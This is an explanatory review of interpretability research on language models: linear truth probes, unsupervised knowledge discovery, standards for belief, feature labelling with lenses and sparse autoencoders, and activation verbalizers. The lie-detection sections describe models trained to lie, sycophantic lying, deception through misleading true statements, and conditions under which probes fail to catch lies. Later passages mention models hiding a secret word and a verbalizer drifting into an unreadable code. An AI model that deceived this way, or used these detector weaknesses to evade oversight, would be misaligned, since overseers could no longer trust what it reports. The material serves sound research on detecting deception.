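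Suppose *g* is (1, 0) and *s* is (0, 2). True plain statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a probe trained on them uses the direction (1, 2). A true negated statement is at (1, −2), which scores 1 − 4 = −3, and a false one scores 3. The probe therefore classifies every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If *s* is (0, 1) instead, all negated statements score zero, and if *s* is shorter than that, the probe classifies them correctly. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements fixes this, because *s* cancels in the average, leaving *g*.

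Marks and Tegmark had observed all three cases in a single model. In early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, true and false statements about cities separated in opposite directions depending on whether they contained "not". The two directions were perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. Accuracy on plain statements therefore couldn't be used to predict which layers would fail on negated ones.

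The second direction may track whether two things belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" would both score high on it, since both pair a city with its country. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature that could behave this way.

A classifier based on the two-dimensional account distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 percent accuracy and detected lies in more complex situations with 95 percent accuracy. Conference slides for *Truth is Universal* give 93.8 percent for lies in 52 realistic scenarios. The account explains why probes failed on negation, but the first direction could still represent common belief rather than truth, because negating a widely believed truth produces a widely disbelieved falsehood.

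### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels, because human labels contain mistakes and people can't supply them for questions they can't answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each question, they make a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record an activation for each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No", and to minimise the average of

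[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, the probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

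The last two rows show that the loss favours extreme answers even when the model's confidence is low, so we can't read the probe's output as a measure of that confidence. The loss also doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50 percent.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When prompts included wrong answers to earlier questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. CCS seemed to be detecting knowledge that the model's answers no longer reflected.

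### What the consistency loss rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimise the loss without detecting knowledge. For example, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no property of the question.

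The proof shows that such probes exist, but they may not be linear, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative. CCS and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50 percent accuracy on the reviews. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy, and these probes differed from the rest only in their random starting point.

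A real dataset would be unlikely to contain the added word "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then stated, at random, that she thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. But Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe would give the same results if it checked whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt, so the probes may not have been tracking opinions at all.

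A third experiment avoids this ambiguity because it never states Alice's opinion on the question being tested. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The other two methods kept high accuracy. This is the best evidence that CCS can find what a character would say (the last column of the first table).

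Levinstein and Herrmann found a simpler failure when they ran CCS on plain facts and their negations in LLaMA 30b. The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. In two of the three layers tested, they gave nearly every plain statement a high probability and nearly every negated one a low probability, so they had learned to detect "not". Subtracting the averages should have prevented this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even when the subtraction works, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

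On the larger Llama 2 models, Marks and Tegmark found CCS about as accurate as probes trained with labels. But the consistency loss may contribute little to that accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS often agreed with a standard method that finds the direction in which the paired activations vary most, without using consistency. Both methods find truth if it is the most prominent difference in a dataset.

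### Four standards for a belief

Even if a probe finds a state that tracks truth, that state may not be something the model believes or uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and rely only on information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four standards that a state can meet to varying degrees: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

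The accuracy standard applies only to statements the model has had the chance to learn. Probes for simple facts meet it, but that doesn't show whether they detect truth or one of the rival properties. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) adds another rival, concluding that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. A probe for recall would miss a false answer the model had assembled from well-remembered facts. Two-way probes also have to classify statements the model has learned nothing about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes.

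A coherent state gives compatible answers when a statement is negated, rephrased or combined with another. The early probes failed on negation, but later ones trained on both affirmative and negated statements do much better. Marks and Tegmark found that for statements joined by "and", truth becomes visible only in later layers, so researchers may have to probe different layers for different sentences. Even perfect coherence wouldn't identify truth, because the claims in a consistent novel are as coherent as real facts.

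**Uniformity** requires the same method of reading the state to work across subjects, which would let researchers use a probe on questions whose answers they don't know. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein found weak evidence against it, because the direction for truth differed even between closely related statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Llama-3.3-70B, where probes for any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four. None of these probes detected sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, appears to have moved the probe directions for ordinary truth and sycophancy apart, since they were more similar in models without it.

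The last standard is that the model uses the state as it would use a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking Llama 2 to label statements about Spanish words "TRUE" or "FALSE" while they moved its activations along a probe's direction. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse.

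| Training data and type of probe (13-billion-parameter model) | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations; mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negations; logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text; mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Likely and unlikely text; logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first row is strong evidence that the model uses the direction, because a direction found with cities changed its judgements about Spanish words. The third row weakens that evidence, because a direction for likely text also had a large effect, although it was a poor guide to truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true statements about Spanish words are also likely ones. Repeating the experiment on negated statements, where likely text tends to be false, would help to separate truth from likelihood.

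Palit and colleagues also provide evidence that information about truth affects the output. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed to both the truthfulness probe's score and the next token lowered the score from 41.9 to 2.9 and changed the next token in 67 percent of cases. But a changed token doesn't show that the model was using the information as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would help a model whether it aimed to inform people or mislead them, so researchers can't say how a belief should affect the output without knowing the model's aims.

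### From truth to lies

A lie detector has to show that a model says one thing while its internal state indicates another. Testing one therefore requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. According to the summary of *Did you lie?*, most existing models trained for such tests haven't been shown to do this. Some may have learned only to produce a specific false sentence after a specific trigger.

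In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to lie and checked their written reasoning for evidence that they believed otherwise. He compared two kinds of activation probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's reasoning. Across 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the models trained to lie, both probes and the output classifier did much worse. The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

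One possible reason for the drop is that a prompt that induces lying leaves its own traces in the activations, and a probe can learn to detect those instead of the lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) finds that probes can also fail in a new context even though a linear reader could still recover the truth. It cites work in which a change of writing style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance, and work that describes context as rotating and rescaling the truth direction. For example, if the direction rotates from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the old probe detects nothing, though a new one would work perfectly. But training a new probe requires labelled examples from the new context, which someone trying to catch an unknown lie doesn't have.

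Even a perfect probe for truth would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some reliably deceive by making misleading statements that aren't false. For example, a seller asked about a car's faults might mislead the buyer by truthfully saying that it passed last month's inspection. A truth probe would correctly classify that answer as true.

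## Naming an internal feature from its inputs and outputs

Researchers who train a probe for truth choose the concept first and then look for a direction. Other researchers start with a part of the network, called a feature, and then have to work out what it stands for. A feature can be a single neuron or a learned direction. A feature description, or label, is a short phrase for what the feature stands for. Evidence for a label can come from the texts that activate the feature or from the words the feature makes the model more likely to output.

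Many of the features in recent work come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that learns to rebuild a target model's activations from a few features at a time, out of a large set. It turns an activation *h* into a list *z* of feature strengths, and then turns that list into an approximate activation *ĥ*:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero, and each column of *D* is the direction that one feature contributes. Training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², often with a penalty that keeps few features active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this objective doesn't reward features for making sense to people. Labels for the features have to come from a separate step.

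### From a direction to a list of words

The logit lens applies the target model's output layer to the residual stream at a middle layer, as if all the remaining layers added nothing. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary:

LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) *U*

LayerNorm rescales the activation, and *U* holds one output vector for each token. The formula can also be applied to a direction, giving the highest scores to the tokens that the direction promotes and the lowest to those it suppresses.

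Suppose activations have two entries and we want to label the direction (2, −1). If we leave out the rescaling, each token's score is the dot product of the direction and the token's output vector.

| Token | Output vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| chien | (1.5, −0.5) | 3.5 |
| café | (0.5, −1) | 2.0 |
| Hund | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| dog | (−1, 0.5) | −2.5 |

The French word for "dog" scores highest and the English one lowest, so "French words" is a reasonable label for the direction. If the direction promoted all non-English words, the German "Hund" should have scored about as high as "chien", but it didn't.

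The logit lens often fails in early layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions with it from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word in more than half the layers was often the input word at that position.

The logit lens, which applies the output layer directly to a middle layer's activation, can mislead for two reasons. First, the later layers' contributions can be far from zero on average, so leaving them out gives the output layer an activation unlike those it normally receives. Second, networks encode the same information differently at different depths. If a middle layer encodes French along (0, 1) and later layers move it to (1, 0), the logit lens will show whatever words lie along (0, 1) at the end of the network.

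To measure the problem, Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability the lens gives each word with the average probability the model's own output gives it. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of two models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

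TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Belrose and colleagues train the matrix *A* and the vector *b* to reproduce the model's final output, which greatly reduces the bias. Because the training target is the model's own prediction and not the correct answer, the lens isn't rewarded for learning facts that the model hasn't learned. But it can still learn to do the work of later layers. If an activation encodes "France" and later layers will use this to produce "Paris", the correction could learn to map "France" directly to "Paris". Belrose and colleagues did find that the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens also tend to have a large influence on the model's output.

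### Concepts longer than one token

All these lenses produce single tokens, but many concepts need several. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and a model should represent the concept "black hole" before reaching it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because "hole black" has the same sum.

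They start from the J-lens, a recent method that replaces the assumption that later layers add nothing with a measurement of what those layers do on average:

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*U* N(*Jh*))

The matrix *J* holds the average change in final activations for a small change in each entry of *h*, N is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

The paper's own method, Concept Lens, takes tokens from this ranking as possible first words and has the model complete each one, with the original prompt in context, to produce candidates. To test a candidate, it instructs the model to keep the candidate in mind, then gives it an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. The activations during that sentence, minus their usual values, give a vector for the candidate. The method ranks candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

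Gong and colleagues tried this on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts in each of five models. The intended concept reached the top ten for 36.6 percent of prompts with the J-lens, 54.5 percent with another recent lens, and 21.7 percent with an earlier method that uses a fixed list of concepts. When they added the intended concept to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2 to 98.8 percent of prompts, so most failures happened because the first step had left it out.

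A plausible candidate is weak evidence by itself, because the model that suggests it has the prompt as input. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time. The match with the activation is better evidence, although a match at any of several layers counted as a success. The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's vector with another's, and the models' answers shifted towards the replacement.

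### Labels from the texts that activate a feature

The other route starts from inputs. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this approach for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. They showed GPT-4 passages in which a neuron was active and had it write a short explanation of the neuron's activation pattern. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations in a given passage. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes.

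For example, suppose a neuron's true activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predicted activations are 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the predictions miss one of the two tokens that activated the neuron, because strong activations have the most influence on the score.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of the labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The researchers also warned that even high-scoring labels could do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because the labels describe only a correlation.

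Like probe accuracy, the score can't distinguish between properties that occur together in the sample. Šekrst and Geld argue that a label that predicts well may therefore describe what a direction does, or only something correlated with it.

### High scores for wrong labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a wrong label can also get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The label is right about the first five, so its mistake can show up only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

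Huang and colleagues tested labels on words chosen to expose mistakes. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 and had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated each neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the label. They found that 64 percent of the words that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50 percent of the words that activated a neuron fit its label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia.

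This test is stricter than the original because it counts any activation above zero. The labels still contain information, since they averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines the two percentages, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But these labels were among the best 0.6 percent by GPT-4's own assessment, and someone relying on them would still often be wrong.

The label people give a feature can depend on which texts they examine. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described dated events, such as a battle or a record contract, and those from a collection of novels described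 people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Across four datasets, the 25 neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. The top sentences for random directions contained a pattern 82 percent of the time, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special.

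Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and share some property, which may be specific to a small part of one dataset. The experiment covered few neurons and concentrated on the last layer, but collecting the top texts from several unrelated datasets before settling on a label is an easy precaution.

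### What activates a feature and what it causes

A label that correctly describes a feature's inputs can still give the wrong idea of its effect. A neuron has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the residual stream. An SAE feature likewise has a row of *E* and a column of *D*. In both cases, the two can correspond to different concepts. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences.

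Huang and colleagues tested neurons' effects by swapping their values between prompts. In one task, they copied values from a prompt about another country into "The capital of Canada is" and checked whether GPT-2 XL named the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words did much better, so the labels had missed neurons that mattered. But they found no single neuron that could change the answer alone in any task, and even the better selection needed hundreds of neurons. Part of the failure therefore comes from labeling neurons one at a time.

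Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared input-based and output-based labels for neurons and SAE features from four language models. They based one set of labels on the passages that activated a feature most. They based a second set on the tokens they got by applying the logit lens to the feature's direction, and a third on the tokens that became more likely when they amplified the feature. For the second and third sets, a language model wrote a description from the list of tokens.

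Every label was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, the target model wrote text with the feature turned up, and then with each of two other features turned up instead. A judge had to pick the text that matched the label, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

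Labels from inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels from outputs did better on the output test, often by up to 15 to 30 percentage points. For neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, labels from inputs passed the input test 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for logit lens labels. Combining the evidence improved scores on both tests, and for Gemma-2 it beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points.

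The input test is easy to pass. The label "Monday" is too narrow for a days-of-the-week feature, but it would pass because sentences about Monday activate the feature more than neutral ones do. A pass therefore shows that a label is relevant, but not that it is complete.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input label with the logit lens label for 100 SAE features. The labels were similar in 41 cases, and in 23 the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together. For example, one feature responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, which suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the last 13 cases, the labels had no clear relation. The researchers chose only features whose labels had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among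 features in general.

Outputs can also help when there are no inputs to examine. Some SAE features, called dead features, never activate on any text in a dataset. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output labels and promoted tokens to write new prompts for 1,850 such features in Gemma-2. The prompts activated 62 percent of the residual stream features and 9.1 percent of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start-of-text marker and one other token, so they show that a feature can activate but not when it does so in ordinary text. Output labels are also limited because a list of tokens poorly describes a feature that tracks, say, a word's position in the sentence.

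The researcher with the French direction can now label it from both its inputs and its outputs. They run a large collection of web pages through the model, and the twenty highest-scoring passages are all French. A language model labels the direction "French text". This label predicts the scores of new passages well, but nearly all the passages that aren't French are English, so the researcher writes some harder examples.

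| Sentences | Average score on the direction |
|---|---|
| French with accents | 6.0 |
| French without accents | 5.8 |
| German | 4.1 |
| English menus with accented dish names | 2.3 |
| Ordinary English | 2.0 |

Accented letters have little effect on the score, so they can't be what the direction mainly tracks. But German text scores about halfway between English and French, which we wouldn't expect from the label "French text".

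The logit lens ranks "est", "dans", "pour" and "avec" highest, common English words lowest, and German words in between. This list gives the label "common French words". A logit lens result from a middle layer might be unreliable, but this one agrees with the earlier experiment, in which moving English sentences along the direction made the model continue them in French. The direction responds most to French and somewhat to German, but it promotes French, so the label "French" describes its effect better than its inputs.

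### Good scores from networks that have learned nothing

Even a label that passes these tests may describe something the target model never had to learn. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. They had a language model label 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels with two methods that require less computation than predicting every activation. In detection, a language model uses the label to pick out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it uses the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

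In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores separated the two better in the smallest model. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The control shows that random networks do so well because each word still has a consistent pattern in them, which an SAE, like a probe, can use. In one random network, the top passages for a feature in layer 24 all had "tasks" as the active word. The label began "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which makes a detector for one word sound like a detector for an idea. Such a label still predicts well because the texts that activate the feature all contain the word.

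Heap and colleagues suggest measuring how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, and some of these broad features still have labels that score well. In random networks, features stay narrow at every depth, and the broader ones tend to have labels that score worse. This supports the view that SAEs find learned concepts in trained networks, but an average label score doesn't show how many they find. Running the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, as careful probing studies do, gives a baseline that a feature's score should exceed.

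### Different starting points, different features

Another difficulty with SAEs is that their features depend partly on chance. Training starts from random weights, which are set by the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and matched up their features. They counted two features as the same if their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

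Only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE on Llama 3 8B had a match in a second SAE. The figure was 42 percent for an SAE with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Larger SAEs had a smaller share of matching features, while SAEs of an older design that penalises the total strength of active features had a larger share.

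A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another SAE. Features that reappeared in more SAEs had better label scores on average, but some that didn't reappear also scored well. One of these was labeled as an abbreviated country name in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the label had a detection score of 0.865. The feature's closest match in the second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

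Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more encouraging results from 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another SAE, though most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The 75 percent figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the target model was different, the SAEs were smaller, and only the decoder vectors had to match.

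The unstable features also mattered less. Removing stable features damaged both the rebuilt activations and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often respond to fragments of spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 percent of their labels, compared with 11.3 percent for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of their labels, compared with 32.0 percent for stable features.

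However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features in different SAEs cover much the same part of activation space and divide it up differently, so they are not just noise. Suppose one SAE has features along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has features along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in the second set has a similarity above 0.67 with any in the first, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets can rebuild the same activations.

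Labelling the first three features and labelling the second three could therefore produce different lists of concepts for the same model, and both lists could score well. A researcher can train a second SAE with a new seed and check whether a labelled feature reappears before treating it as one of the model's own concepts. If it doesn't reappear, its label describes one possible way of dividing the activations.

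## Translating activations into sentences with a second model

A feature's label describes only one part of an activation, so someone with labels for all the active features still has to work out what they mean together. Verbalizers avoid this step by producing sentences about the whole activation. The simplest ones need no training, because a language model can already complete, repeat and summarise text, and can sometimes do the same with an activation.

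### Inserting an activation into a prompt

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) take an activation from one prompt and insert it into another. Suppose they run the target model on a sentence about France and save the activation for "France" at one layer. They then run the model on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is", replace the activation at X with the saved one, and run the remaining layers. If the model continues with "Paris", the saved activation contained enough information to identify the country. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes in at the last layer.

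Other prompts produce longer descriptions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used one to describe a model's activations at the last word of "Alexander the Great", layer by layer. The descriptions were about Great Britain at first, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. On twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the method did significantly better than probes on six and about as well on five, although it needs no training examples.

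Like the tuned lens, this method can add information of its own, so the answer "Paris" doesn't show that the activation contained more than "France". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this. Their method guarantees only that any information from the original text comes through the activation, because the second prompt doesn't include that text.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert activations into requests to repeat or summarise a message, and they try to measure how much the model adds. For each word of the description, they calculate

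relevance = P(word | earlier words, activation) − P(word | earlier words)

Suppose the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". After "Mount", the word "Everest" might have a probability of 0.9 with the activation and 0.3 without it, which gives a relevance of 0.6. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.95 with the activation and 0.94 without it, a relevance of only 0.01. The activation seems responsible for "Everest", while "attraction" could just be the model continuing its own sentence. The activation could still contain the information behind a low-scoring word, since the earlier words may already have made that word likely.

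In a test on text-based games, the method correctly identified which of two states an object was in about 60 to 80 percent of the time, similar to a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

### Training a model to answer questions

Barez and colleagues point out that methods like Patchscopes give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore train a copy of the target model to read activations. They put an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary message and save the target model's activations for the message. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the instruction. The copy then receives the activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the answer.

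The answers in the training data describe the instruction, not the target model's state. If the target model had ignored the instruction, the correct answer would still be "like a pirate". Barez and colleagues also question how well the learned translation carries over to new cases.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve this by training on about a million examples that were more varied. They combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, from seven classification datasets. In a third task, the model predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the text whose activations it receives. This task can use any text because it needs no labels.

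An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. Early in the oracle's network, Karvonen and colleagues add the target model's activation *v* to the placeholder's own activation *h*, after giving *v* the same length as *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5. An inserted activation of (0, 20) shrinks to that length, becoming (0, 5), and adding it to *h* gives (3, 9). Matching the lengths lets one oracle read activations from different layers without a separate adjustment for each.

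Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that another team had trained to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracles had never received activations from such models before, but they named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier activation-reading method. They also did better than earlier activation-reading methods on two other kinds of secret, though prompting the model itself worked better for one of the three kinds. In another test, the prompt contained only the name of an invented person whose biography the target model had learned. Oracles for open models answered questions about that person correctly roughly 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies.

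An oracle also answers when it has little information, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question shifted scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question also hints at a plausible answer, so the oracle can guess without relying on the activation.

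### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA) at Anthropic, and it needs no questions. It pairs a verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation. It processes the passages, and a learned linear map converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. Šekrst and Geld explain that this conversion is necessary because processing a description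 of a text puts the network in a different region of activation space from processing the text itself.

Plain copies trained badly because the verbalizer, which had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a **warm start**. They cut texts off at random points and save the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then lists the features of each text that a language model would use to predict what comes next. For a text that ends in the middle of the Korean dynasty name "Joseon", Opus 4.5 writes that the name needs completing and that the text is a formal historical chronicle. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 is given the text but not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the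 activation contains, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

In the main stage of training, the pair learns to make the reconstruction loss as small as possible:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights to bring its output for each description closer to *h*.

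The verbalizer needs a different method because it outputs whole words. A slight change to its weights changes the probability of each word, but a word itself can't be adjusted slightly to improve the reconstruction, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, it writes several descriptions of one activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. If four descriptions have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the average error is 0.4, so training makes the description with an error of 0.2 more likely and the two with errors of 0.5 less likely.

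With this reward alone, the pair could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for moving away from the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, it maximises

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² − β · Σ *p* log(*p*/*p*₀)

The sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probability *p* that the verbalizer gives each possible next token with the probability *p*₀ it gave that token after the warm start. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. If the verbalizer used to choose between two words with equal probability and now chooses one of them 90 percent of the time, the sum is 0.37. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) use 0.01 in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

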